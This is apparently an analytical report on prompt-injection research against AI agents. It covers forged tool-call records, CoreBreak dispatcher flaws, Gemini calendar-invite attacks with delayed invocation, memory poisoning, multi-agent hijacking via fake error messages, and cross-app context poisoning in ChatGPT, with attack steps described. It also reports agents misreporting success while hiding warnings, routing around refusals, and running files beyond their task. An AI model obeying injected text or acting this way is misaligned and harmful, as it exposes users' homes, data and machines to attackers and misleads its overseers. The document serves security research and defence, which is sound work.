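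In the third attack, the text imitates the record of a tool call. Someone submits a code change whose description contains a fake call to the tool that reads the code, followed by a fake result showing harmless code. The agent reads the description, skips the inspection as though it had already done it, and moves to merge the real, malicious code. In the notation of Ying and colleagues, the fake record belongs to the retrieved content $C_t$, but the model treats it as part of the history $H_{t-1}$. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to both attacks on coding agents.

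Most of these agents asked for permission first, but this helped less than one would expect. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without showing which one. The coding agents displayed their reasons for running a command, which were based on the forged facts and so seemed to describe a routine step. A developer who opened the code separately would catch the fraud, but the agent was meant to save that work.

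The attacker must know the format in which the agent packs its data. This is easy to find if the agent is open source or runs on the attacker's own machine. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to find, but the researchers recovered those too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have confirmed that the attack is valid, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Woohyuk Choi told the site in July 2026 that his team knew of no fix, shipped or planned. There was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

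### Why filters miss false facts

A filter against prompt injection looks for instructions in text that should contain only data. The forged email contains no instructions, just a name and an ordinary message, and whether the name is false depends on where it appears in the record.

Choi and colleagues compared injected instructions with data injections on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The benchmark's 935 injected instructions succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with no added defence. The researchers' own 108 data injections succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that scans incoming text, flagged 326 of the injected instructions and none of the data injections.

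Checking the agent's actions instead of its input did little better. AlignmentCheck, a tool from the same family, uses a language model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through and sent the other 14 to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. This is unsurprising, because the action does fit the request. The user asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, and the agent is applying what it takes to be that fix. Choi and colleagues make a similar point about defences that set a plan of tool calls in advance. False data can still fill in the arguments without changing the plan. The defence they tested, IsolateGPT, reduced the rate only to 40.7 percent.

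A data injection could count as a success when the agent merely gave a wrong final answer, such as a total that included a fake transaction, so 49.1 percent is not the rate at which the attacks produced a harmful tool call. The 0.2 percent for injected orders is also less reassuring than it seems, because those orders come from a public benchmark and use familiar wording. Ye and colleagues' agents also resisted familiar orders almost perfectly until the attack included fake reasoning.

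### Calls with no model turn behind them

In all the attacks described so far, the model reads some text and then emits a call. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented attacks that can work without the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they found flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web development tools company Vercel, and called the common pattern CoreBreak.

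A dispatcher should run a tool call only when the model has just emitted it. The vulnerable software ran data formatted as a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. This check was missing in each case, although the attackers needed quite different things to exploit the flaw.

| Software | What the attacker needed | What the code accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted service | An authenticated account | A tool call in the last message of a request | The server rejects tool calls that the caller supplies there |
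| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, confirmations | A way to alter or add events in the session history | A forged approval for a tool | Version 2.5.0 checks the approval against the recorded call |
| The same kit, resumable mode | A way to submit events as the user, with this optional mode on | A tool call inside a user's message | Version 2.5.0 rejects such calls |
| Vercel's connectors for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox | A request from any process that had an approved script's path in its command line | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 require a one-time authorisation |

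AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) confirms that the service could run a named tool "without model mediation". (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Safety rules in the system prompt had no effect on such a call, because no model read them. The damage was limited to the tools the customer had configured, so deployments without tools were not at risk. AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers by July 31, 2026, so customers had nothing to install.

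The fix doesn't cover Strands, AWS's open-source agent library, which can also run a tool call directly from the message history. AWS considers this the customer's responsibility and has documented it, warning customers to build the history from the application's own records and never from input a caller can influence. According to The Hacker News, an application is exposed only if it lets untrusted parties supply or change the structured messages in that history.

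Google's software lets a developer mark a tool as sensitive, so that the agent pauses until a person approves the call. A flaw undermined this safeguard. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the software didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed approval, or that the approved arguments matched those of the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

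Vercel's flaw was local and was rated 6.3. Its connectors let a coding agent inside a sandbox use certain tools outside it. They identified the permitted helper program by looking for its path in a process's command line, but any other program could include the same path in its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists secret lookups, deployment operations and calls to cloud services among the tools within reach. NIST's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the same weakness in the Codex connector, though it mistakenly names the OpenCode package.

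Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, a security company's commentary on the talk, distinguishes CoreBreak from prompt injection. When a stranger emails a user, an application normally passes the text on as the content of a message, and the text doesn't become a structured tool call just because it looks like one. To exploit the AWS flaw, an attacker had to be able to submit the request itself. The two kinds of attack could still be combined. For instance, an injected instruction could lead a coding agent to install a malicious package, which would then be running inside the sandbox, as the Vercel flaw required. The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed.

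### What a strict parser can repair

Ordinary code can close the dispatcher flaws completely, but it has to check more than a call's form, because the forged calls were well formed. AWS's server checks who supplied the call. Google's software compares an approval with the call in the session record. Vercel's relay accepts a request only once, and only if it matches the tool name and input that the model has just emitted. Because these checks are exact comparisons, rewording doesn't help an attacker get past them. But they establish only that the call came from the model, so the repaired dispatcher will still run a stranger's command if a forged comment has led the model to emit it.

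Code can guarantee that outside text never produces the genuine control tokens for role markers, but not that the model will ignore an imitation. A filter could delete every typed marker it recognises, but Chang and colleagues found that forged markers still worked better than the plain attack after a tenth of their characters were randomly changed. A filter also has no marker to delete when the injected text merely sounds like a user.

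The forged emails and comments are harder still, because the parser correctly identifies one email from one sender. The error occurs later, when the model reads the same characters. Choi and colleagues tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. This cut the attacks on JSON to 3 percent or less, but correct answers to harmless questions fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent, because web addresses and file paths also need those characters.

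Random identifiers do better where the attacker has to name something specific. When Choi and colleagues gave page elements unpredictable identifiers, no attack with a missing or wrong identifier succeeded, but attacks that guessed the identifier correctly again succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time. In the full agent test, adding random suffixes to field names reduced the success rate of data injections from 49.1 to 28.7 percent and only slightly reduced ordinary performance. Most of the remaining successes added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, and the model counted the item despite its wrong suffix.

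Code could make some of these decisions instead of the model. The program that fetched the GitHub comments has a record of who wrote each one. It could refuse any command that didn't come from a maintainer if it could trace the command to a comment, but the context doesn't record where commands came from. CaMeL, a research system, labels each piece of data with its origin and carries the label through later steps. In its strictest mode, it stopped all 108 data injections, but the agent completed 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without CaMeL.

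## How can text read by one agent make another agent act?

In an application with several agents, the agent that reads a stranger's text often can't do much harm by itself. A calendar agent can list, create and delete events, but it can't open a window in someone's home. To open the window, an attacker has to make an order pass from the calendar agent to the agent that controls the home, and developers write rules to stop this. Gemini already had such rules in early 2025, when Nassi and colleagues used a calendar invitation to open an apartment's windows.

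### From a calendar entry to a window

Gemini's orchestrator could call agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home, and a "Utilities" agent that could open apps and web addresses on an Android phone.

Two rules kept these agents apart. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent itself. Each agent's context was also private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output. According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, Google's protections also stopped an injection from immediately activating an unrelated agent.

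The attack needed two messages from the user:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with injected text in its title, and the event appears in the user's calendar.
2. The user asks Gemini about this week's events. The orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which fetches them.
3. The calendar agent returns the list, including the titles, so the attacker's text is now in the orchestrator's context.
4. Gemini tells the user about the events. Nothing else happens yet, because the injected instruction is to wait for a particular kind of reply, such as a word of thanks.
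5. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator reads the conversation again, treats the condition as met, and starts the home agent, which opens the window.

The attack broke neither of the two rules. The orchestrator started the home agent, as the first rule required. The home agent never saw the calendar agent's private context, and didn't need to, because the order had already reached the orchestrator as ordinary output. The rules limited which agents could start or read one another, but not what an agent's output could contain. Such a limit would be hard to add here, because a calendar agent has to report event titles to be much use.

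The injected titles combined several control keywords. One part imitated the end of the calendar data, so that the rest would seem to come from somewhere else. Other parts @-mentioned the agent to use, imitated a tool call, and claimed that the user had given Gemini a new role. Nassi and colleagues didn't test the parts separately, so their study can't show which ones Gemini responded to.

The notation from the first section shows why the timing restriction failed. Once the calendar agent has returned its list, the orchestrator's two decisions are

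$$\mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ \text{"events?"},\ H,\ C \oplus \delta) = \emptyset$$

$$\mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ \text{"thanks"},\ H',\ \emptyset) = (\text{open window},\ \mathbf{args}), \qquad \delta \in H'.$$

At the first decision, the attacker's text $\delta$ is in newly retrieved content, and the orchestrator makes no further calls. By the second decision, $\delta$ is in the history $H'$, and the application is handling no new outside content. So a rule that blocks sensitive calls only while the application is handling outside content will not block them on the second turn.

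### Where delayed invocation came from

Delayed invocation makes an injected instruction wait for a later user message. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) credits the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger with first demonstrating it against Gemini, in February 2024. He had found it in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, and he described it in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

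Rehberger noticed that injected text could make Gemini call its flight, hotel and YouTube extensions, several of them in one turn. It could not make Gemini call the Workspace extension, which had access to the user's emails and documents. Google had apparently foreseen the danger and blocked that extension whenever untrusted data entered the conversation. But the block lasted only for the turn in which the data arrived. Rehberger sent an email containing an instruction that would apply to the user's next request. After the user asked Gemini about the email and then typed something else, Gemini searched the user's Drive and printed a document's contents in the chat.

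He thought the immediate impact was limited because the document appeared only in the user's own chat, and Google had already closed one route for sending such text to an attacker. He warned that an extension able to write or post content would make the technique much more serious. The calendar attacks a year later confirmed this, because by then Gemini had agents that could change things in the user's home and on their phone.

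In February 2025 Rehberger applied the same technique to Gemini's long-term memory, which carries facts about the user between conversations. Gemini normally avoided saving memories while it processed an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that a document could get around this by leading Gemini to include a conditional instruction in its summary, followed by an innocent question. When the user gave one of several common answers, Gemini saved false facts about the user's name, age and opinions.

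Rehberger infers from Gemini's behaviour that it treats the trigger word as the user's own request for the action, which fits the evidence. The word comes from the user, who doesn't know what it means in this conversation, so a check on who spoke last wouldn't flag it.

Google rated the memory attack low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger agreed that the attack resembles phishing, because the user has to keep talking, and that Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. He still thought the effect on an individual could be significant, because a false memory can influence every later conversation. He recommended requiring confirmation for sensitive calls for as long as untrusted data remains in the context, not just during one turn.

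The technique was less reliable on ChatGPT. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger reports that it worked a few times to write to ChatGPT's memory from a web page, but that it was "flaky". Documents from a connected Google Drive didn't need the delay, because ChatGPT saved memories from them immediately. OpenAI closed his report on the memory problem as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

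### What the Gemini study measured

Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 attack scenarios in five classes. They ran their experiments on their own accounts and devices, against Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The table lists each scenario with the researchers' risk rating.

| Class | What the injected text does | Scenarios and ratings |
|---|---|---|
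| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Stores false information for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read the text use another of its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Makes the orchestrator start a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
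| Automatic app invocation | Makes the Utilities agent open an app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

Nine of the 14 scenarios cross from one agent to another, including eight of the ten that rate high or above. An attacker who controls a calendar title can mislead or insult the user and interfere with the calendar without crossing to another agent, but must cross to reach the house, the camera and the mailbox.

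Nassi and colleagues did not run new demonstrations for three of the scenarios. For disinformation, they relied on Rehberger's memory attack. They inferred that phishing would work because they had made Gemini show the user a link to a fundraising page. They extrapolated the worm from the email theft, reasoning that an attacker could collect the victim's contacts and send each of them the same injected text.

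The paper's best-known figure is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. (Its own list has ten such threats out of 14, which is 71 percent.) This isn't a success rate. The researchers adapted a risk-scoring method from the car industry, in which each threat gets a likelihood $L$ and an impact, and a table $M$ turns the pair into a rating:

$$L = \frac{e + x + w + k + p + u}{6}, \qquad \text{risk} = M\big(L,\ \max(\text{financial},\ \text{operational},\ \text{safety},\ \text{privacy})\big).$$

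The six likelihood factors are the equipment the attacker needs ($e$), expertise ($x$), window of opportunity ($w$), prior knowledge ($k$), preparation time ($p$) and what the user has to do ($u$). Each runs from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. By the paper's description, a typical calendar attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, for an average of 2.5, just over the 2.4 needed for "very likely".

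The six factors don't include how often Gemini obeyed the injected text, so an attack that worked once in fifty attempts would get the same score as one that worked every time. The paper reports neither success rates nor numbers of attempts. "Very likely" here means that almost anyone could try the attack with few resources. It doesn't measure the chance that a malicious invitation would have worked on a Gemini user.

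The impact scores also involve a lot of judgement. Opening a window rates as "critical" for privacy, because somebody could then photograph the user at home, and as "severe", the next level down, because a burglar could climb in. Another assessor might reverse these ratings, or lower both for a flat on the tenth floor.

Google and the researchers also disagree somewhat about how easily a stranger could get the text into the calendar. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through an email subject or a document title. They also write in their paper that a stricter calendar setting may not stop a colleague, a spouse or anyone else the user already knows, some of whom have motives to spy on the user.

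### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Google's statement in the paper lists three main changes. Gemini now asks for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including device control and actions that cross between applications. It also handles suspicious web addresses more strictly, and classifiers look for malicious instructions in the content it reads. Google says it tested these measures by rerunning the original attacks and many variations.

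The statement calls the scenarios in the research "theoretical", although the researchers filmed the attacks in a real apartment. Wen was less dismissive in the interview, saying that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws but that the work had directly accelerated Google's rollout of defences.

A SafeBreach researcher independently tested Google's changes. When he tried the old form of delayed invocation, Gemini refused every time, although SafeBreach's post doesn't give the number of attempts. He then bypassed the new checks with an attack that started from messaging-app notifications, and reproduced nearly all the earlier outcomes. SafeBreach reported the bypass to Google on August 17, 2025, and on November 14 Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks in the report.

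This episode casts doubt on one part of the original risk assessment. Nassi and colleagues had recalculated the ratings on the assumption that Gemini would have a set of additional defences, which they did not test, and the likelihood of every class fell to "unlikely". They assumed that a successful attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Google's measures were not identical to the proposed set, so the later attack doesn't refute the estimate directly. But SafeBreach's researcher got past the real measures by trial and error in conversations with Gemini, which suggests that Nassi and colleagues overestimated what an attacker would need.

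In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on." Google lists several defenses for Workspace Studio, its product for building automated workflows: a series of classifiers, separation of identities, user confirmation, and checks while an agent runs. One of the classifiers examines the prompt, context and output together for signs that the system has drifted from its task.

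The changes in Google's statement make the orchestrator less likely to act on an injected order, or give the user a chance to refuse, but none stops it from reading what its agents return. Meanwhile, Google has been giving the orchestrator more to do. *Less switching, more flow* (Daley, 2026) announced that users can start tasks across several Workspace apps from Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides or Chat, with Gemini coordinating the work. These tasks depend on using text from one app to decide what to do in another.

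### Hijacking a team of agents

In the Gemini attacks, the injected text passed from one agent to the orchestrator, which then started a different agent. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied this kind of attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, in systems where another agent can run programs on the user's computer. The attack succeeded at rates that varied with the model and the design of the system.

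Researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. A standard AutoGen team has an orchestrator and separate agents for opening files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The agents send each other the content they were asked for, along with metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, that the system uses to decide what to do next.

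The attack disguises content as metadata. A user asks the system to show a file or web page that the attacker has filled with a fake error message. According to the message, the content is unavailable until the system runs some code, which the attacker has supplied. The file agent reports the error, and the orchestrator, trying to complete the user's request, tells the code-running agent to run the code. In most of the experiments, the code would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

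Triedman and colleagues describe a run of the system as a sequence of actions by agents $A_1$ to $A_n$. If $\sigma(d')$ is the action of reading the attacker's document $d'$, a hijacked run has the form

$$A_1^{\alpha} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow A_n^{\sigma(d')} \rightarrow \text{attack trace}.$$

Everything up to the reading of the document is what the user wanted, and everything after it serves the attacker.

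The table gives results for a web version of the attack, in which a page leads the system to download and process a malicious file. The researchers tested three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials for each combination. The last two columns show how often the malicious code ran when they replaced the fake error messages with established injection templates, and when the user asked for it directly. All figures are percentages.

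| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Stated average | Established injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 58 | 0 | 26 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 64 | – | 1 |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | – | – | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 45 | 0 | 50 |

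The paper reports that malicious code ran in 45 to 64 percent of trials, averaged across models. This doesn't quite match the simple means of the individual models' figures, which range from 48.5 to 76.5 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either calculation the attack often succeeded, and it succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen's Round-Robin arrangement.

Round-Robin's agents take turns in a fixed order. No orchestrator chooses the next agent, so the attacker can't redirect that choice. The attack still worked because the fixed order doesn't limit what each agent does on its turn, and the code-running agent eventually gets a turn and can read what the others have reported.

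Success rates also depended on how the attacker delivered the text. When the user asked for a malicious local file, the attack succeeded on average in 58 to 77 percent of trials in CrewAI and the three AutoGen arrangements, but in only 3 percent in MetaGPT. A web page that contained both the fake error and the code succeeded in 19 to 22 percent of AutoGen trials. A screenshot of a malicious page, with no readable text behind it, succeeded more often, in 27 to 36 percent. Stealing data was usually harder than opening a reverse shell, probably because it took more steps. In CrewAI with GPT-4o in every role, data theft succeeded in 37 percent of trials from a local file and 27 percent from the web.

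By the definitions used so far, control-flow hijacking is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the instruction is written as an error report instead of an order. Triedman and colleagues argue that it is a different attack, because established injections almost never worked on the same systems. Their comparison used three templates from earlier research, so it shows that well-known wording failed but doesn't rule out that other ordinary injections could work.

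### Why the refusals didn't protect the system

GPT-4o could usually recognise the malicious code. When the user asked for it outright, the model refused in 72 percent of trials and never ran it. In the web attack, systems built on the same model ran it in 58 to 90 percent of trials. GPT-4o-mini refused direct requests even more often, in 86 percent of trials, and was the model in the combination that failed every time. (The Gemini models never refused, and ran the code in about 40 percent of direct requests, so for them there was less of a safeguard to get round.)

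The attack works partly because no single agent has to make the whole mistake. The file agent is right to report an error, and an orchestrator is supposed to look for a way past errors. The code-running agent normally gets its instructions from the orchestrator, so when the attacker's request arrives that way, it looks like the decision of a trusted agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, with several deputies passing the request along. Triedman and colleagues compare it to laundering, because each agent that repeats the request makes it look more legitimate.

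One agent's refusal also sometimes failed to reach another. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success without mentioning the problem. The orchestrator saw only this report and told the coding agent to run the code.

Even when a refusal had an effect, the system could work around it. One CrewAI orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and tried to read it safely. It created and read a dummy file, found that this wasn't what the user had asked for, then returned to the original and executed it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce a reverse shell, so the file agent wrote one with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. A chatbot's refusal normally ends the attempt, but a team of agents may keep looking for another way to finish the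 task.

This persistence can cause trouble even when the user asks for something harmless. In one test, the researchers asked an AutoGen team to describe a benign file in a folder that also contained attack files. After finishing the task, the team explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it. These cases are anecdotes from the logs, and the paper doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred. But they show why testing each agent in isolation can miss a failure of the system.

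### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated its experiments with current ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, and it demonstrated a control-flow hijack on GPT-5.2. The target was harder because every agent had its own copy of CaMeL, the research defence that tracks where data comes from. In each agent, a planning model wrote a program of tool calls without seeing any untrusted data, and a second model with no access to tools processed that data.

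The system had an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to also email the information to an outside address. The database agent fetched the records, and neither it nor the orchestrator changed its plan. But the orchestrator's plan included inserting the summary into a written instruction for the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model read that instruction, including the attacker's part, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then the email.

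Each copy of CaMeL had worked as intended. The trouble was that an agent treats whoever calls it as its user. If $g$ is the orchestrator's own wording and $s(C_t)$ is its summary of the retrieved content, the notification agent receives

$$I_u^{\text{notify}} = g \oplus s(C_t).$$

Text that counted as untrusted content for the orchestrator reaches the next agent as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In the Gemini attacks, an agent's output carried the injected text up to the orchestrator, whereas here the orchestrator's instruction carries it down to another agent. The fake errors used by Triedman and colleagues were passed in both directions.

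Protecting the agents individually still helped against attacks that had to hijack the agent that first read the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an attack in which public data tricks a database agent into opening a private database. It failed in all five trials because the agent had fixed its plan before it saw the data. Five trials are few, but there is good reason to expect this result when an agent plans first.

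They also give a general argument that the problem extends beyond their example. They define a system's control flow as intact if its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted results can select among branches of that plan but can't add new ones. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do, they conclude that a hierarchy of two or more agents violates this condition if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if each agent satisfies the condition by itself. The argument applies to agents that pass each other's results along as ordinary instructions, and it shows that a hijack is possible for some request, not that one is likely.

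Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the AgentDojo benchmark to teams of agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent had its own copy of it. A version that also preserves provenance between agents reduced this to 0.0 percent. Together, the 0.2 percent rate and the successful hijack show that a defence can stop almost every attack in a standard benchmark and still fail against one designed for the gap between two agents.

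*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections carried in messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for attacks that entered directly and tried to replace the orchestrator's task. The paper also describes attacks on routing, in which injected text makes the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent, such as a compliance task to a coding agent that lacks the relevant safeguards.

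These rates are lower than most of those from 2025, but they don't show how much the models have improved, because the studies used different attacks, tasks and systems. An error message designed to get code executed is a more specialised attack than those in a general benchmark. A fair comparison would run the fake errors against current models in the same frameworks.

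## How can separately built apps and agents misuse one another?

Google built all of Gemini's agents, so it knew what each one could do and could write rules for all of them. Third-party apps have no common designer. The company behind a hotel-booking app doesn't know which other apps its users have connected, and it can't inspect those apps or control what they add to the conversation. If one of them is malicious, or merely passes on text from a malicious web page, the hotel app may receive calls that look exactly like legitimate ones.

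### Forged requests between plugins

ChatGPT already had this weakness in 2023, when plugins let it call outside services such as travel sites and web-page readers. Johann Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) that injected text in the data one plugin retrieves could make ChatGPT call another. In his example, the injected text made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin.

Rehberger saw this as a variant of cross-site request forgery and suggested the name "Cross Plugin Request Forgery". In the older attack, an attacker's page might cause a bank customer's browser to request a transfer. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that identifies the customer, so the request looks valid to the bank. With plugins, ChatGPT takes the browser's place. It has the user's permission to call the travel service, and the service can't detect that the request began with an attacker's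 text.

The comparison is less useful for finding a fix. Many websites stop forged requests by putting an unpredictable token in their own forms and rejecting any request without it. The attacker's page can't read the token, so it can't produce a valid request. A travel service could also require a token from ChatGPT, but the token would prove only that the call came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT would attach it to every call, including those that an attacker prompted.

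The plugin version is also easier to carry out in one respect. To forge a web request, the attacker must work out in advance the format that the bank expects. An injected instruction can describe the goal in plain English, because ChatGPT has the plugin's description and can fill in the arguments itself.

Rehberger's example only searched for flights, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often the trick worked. The same post also described how to extract data from a conversation. ChatGPT automatically displayed images from outside web addresses, and an injected instruction could make it build an address containing a summary of the chat. Loading the image then sent the summary to the attacker's server.

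Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI on April 9, 2023. OpenAI eventually told him that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes to prevent the attack. It has since retired plugins, which ended this version of cross-plugin request forgery. Rehberger had also questioned why plugins needed access to the whole conversation or the ability to trigger other plugins. The same question applies to the apps that ChatGPT now offers.

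### An app that writes to the model

OpenAI's directory listed 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 on May 4, 2026, when Wang and colleagues took their snapshot. All but 32 came from third parties. An app can display its own interface inside the chat, such as a map or a list of hotels.

ChatGPT keeps the apps' programs separate. When Wang and colleagues had one app try to call another app's tool directly, ChatGPT returned an error every time. Only the model can call the tools of every connected app, so a malicious app has to get the model to make the call by putting text where the model will read it.

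OpenAI documents a way for an app to post a follow-up message to the conversation, which the model then responds to. Sensible uses include a language-learning app requesting a personalised review sentence after each vocabulary quiz, and a recipe app asking what the cook could substitute for an ingredient. Wang and colleagues found the feature in 75 of the 888 apps. They argue that removing it would break "a substantial fraction" of existing apps, though 8 percent seems small for that description. They argue more convincingly that apps would still have other ways to reach the model without it.

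They tested these routes on GPT-5.5 Thinking, the newest model in the study. The table describes the main ones by function.

| Route for an app's text | Did it reach the model? | Did it change later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up message | Yes | Yes |
| A suggested reply that the user has to send | Yes | Yes |
| The description of a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Structured data in a tool's result | Yes | No, the model resisted every variant |
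| Plain text in the result of a tool with its own interface | No, ChatGPT removed it | No |
| Saved settings of the app's interface | No | No |

The fourth row doesn't quite fit with the rest of the paper, which treats tool results and follow-up messages as equivalent routes for an attack. GPT-5.5 Thinking ignored orders in a tool's structured result but obeyed them in a follow-up message, although according to the paper both arrive with the low priority of tool output. This may be because developers have trained models heavily against orders in tool results, since researchers usually put them there. The study didn't test this explanation.

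### The hotel in the wrong city

In the main demonstration, a user planning a trip to Tokyo has connected a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. The user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo, and the attractions app returns a genuine list. It also posts a follow-up message claiming that the user is really going to Osaka and that hotel searches should use that city. The message includes an order to reply with only a short pleasantry, so the user sees the list and a wish for a good trip.

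Later the user asks for hotels. ChatGPT calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the app correctly returns hotels in Osaka. A user who notices will probably blame the hotel app or ChatGPT. They are unlikely to suspect the attractions app, because it did what they asked several messages ago.

Wang and colleagues call this cross-app context poisoning. The name alludes to DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the stored records that computers use to look up web addresses, so later lookups go wrong. Here the conversation is the stored record, and the false statement about Osaka stays in it after the attractions app has finished.

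The researchers tried two styles of injected instruction. A conditional instruction waits until the user asks for hotels and then changes the city, which makes it a form of delayed invocation. An imperative instruction tells the model to call the hotel app at once. With $\delta$ for the attacker's text, the two calls look like this in the notation from the first section:

$$\text{conditional: } \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ \text{"hotels?"},\ H \oplus \delta_{\text{cond}},\ \emptyset) = (\text{find hotels},\ \text{Osaka})$$

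$$\text{imperative: } \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ \text{"viewpoints?"},\ H,\ \delta_{\text{imp}}) = (\text{find hotels},\ \text{Osaka})$$

Both attacks produce the same call, but from different user requests. In the conditional attack, the user asked for hotels and ChatGPT called the right tool with one wrong argument, so a safeguard that compares the tool with the request would miss the attack. In the imperative attack, the user asked only about viewpoints, so the hotel search doesn't match the request, and an attentive user might notice that too. But an imperative instruction doesn't depend on the user asking for hotels, which would make it more dangerous if the second app could confirm a booking or send a message.

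### What six ticks can tell us

Both styles worked on all six models the researchers tested: o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's follow-up message as coming from the user, while the others treated it as tool output. This made the attack simpler, because the app could write in the first person, as though the user were correcting an earlier statement.

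ChatGPT's software also accepted some undocumented options that gave an app's message more authority and made it harder for the user to see. The attack worked without these options, and no third-party app used them in the code that Wang and colleagues could analyse.

The results show that the attack is possible on each model but not how likely it is to work. The researchers ran several fresh chats for each model and style, but they report only a tick for success, without the number of attempts or failures. A tick could mean ten successes out of ten or two out of ten. The paper also claims that conditional instructions are more reliable than imperative ones. This is plausible, since the model is already about to search for hotels when the conditional instruction takes effect, but both styles got the same ticks, so the published results can't support the comparison.

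The researchers also wrote both apps. Their hotel app had a single tool, whose first argument was the location, so that they could easily see whether the city had changed. A commercial app might have a dozen tools and ask for dates and the number of guests, and the model might then repeat the city to the user before searching. The test app couldn't book anything, so the test didn't show whether ChatGPT's requests for approval would have stopped a more harmful call. The paper also doesn't report how many messages could pass before the false instruction lost its effect.

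A real attacker would first have to get the malicious app through OpenAI's review, which the researchers didn't attempt, for good ethical reasons. They argue that review offers limited protection because apps often assemble their follow-up messages while running, using text from the developer's server. Reviewers see the app as submitted, so they would have to judge messages that don't exist yet. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what its reviewers check.

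The paper lists other attacks that the same design should allow, though it doesn't test them. An app might plant a false preference in ChatGPT's long-term memory, or have the model include another app's data in a summary and send it out. It might also tell the model never to use a competitor's app. The competitor's servers would then receive fewer calls but show no sign of an attack.

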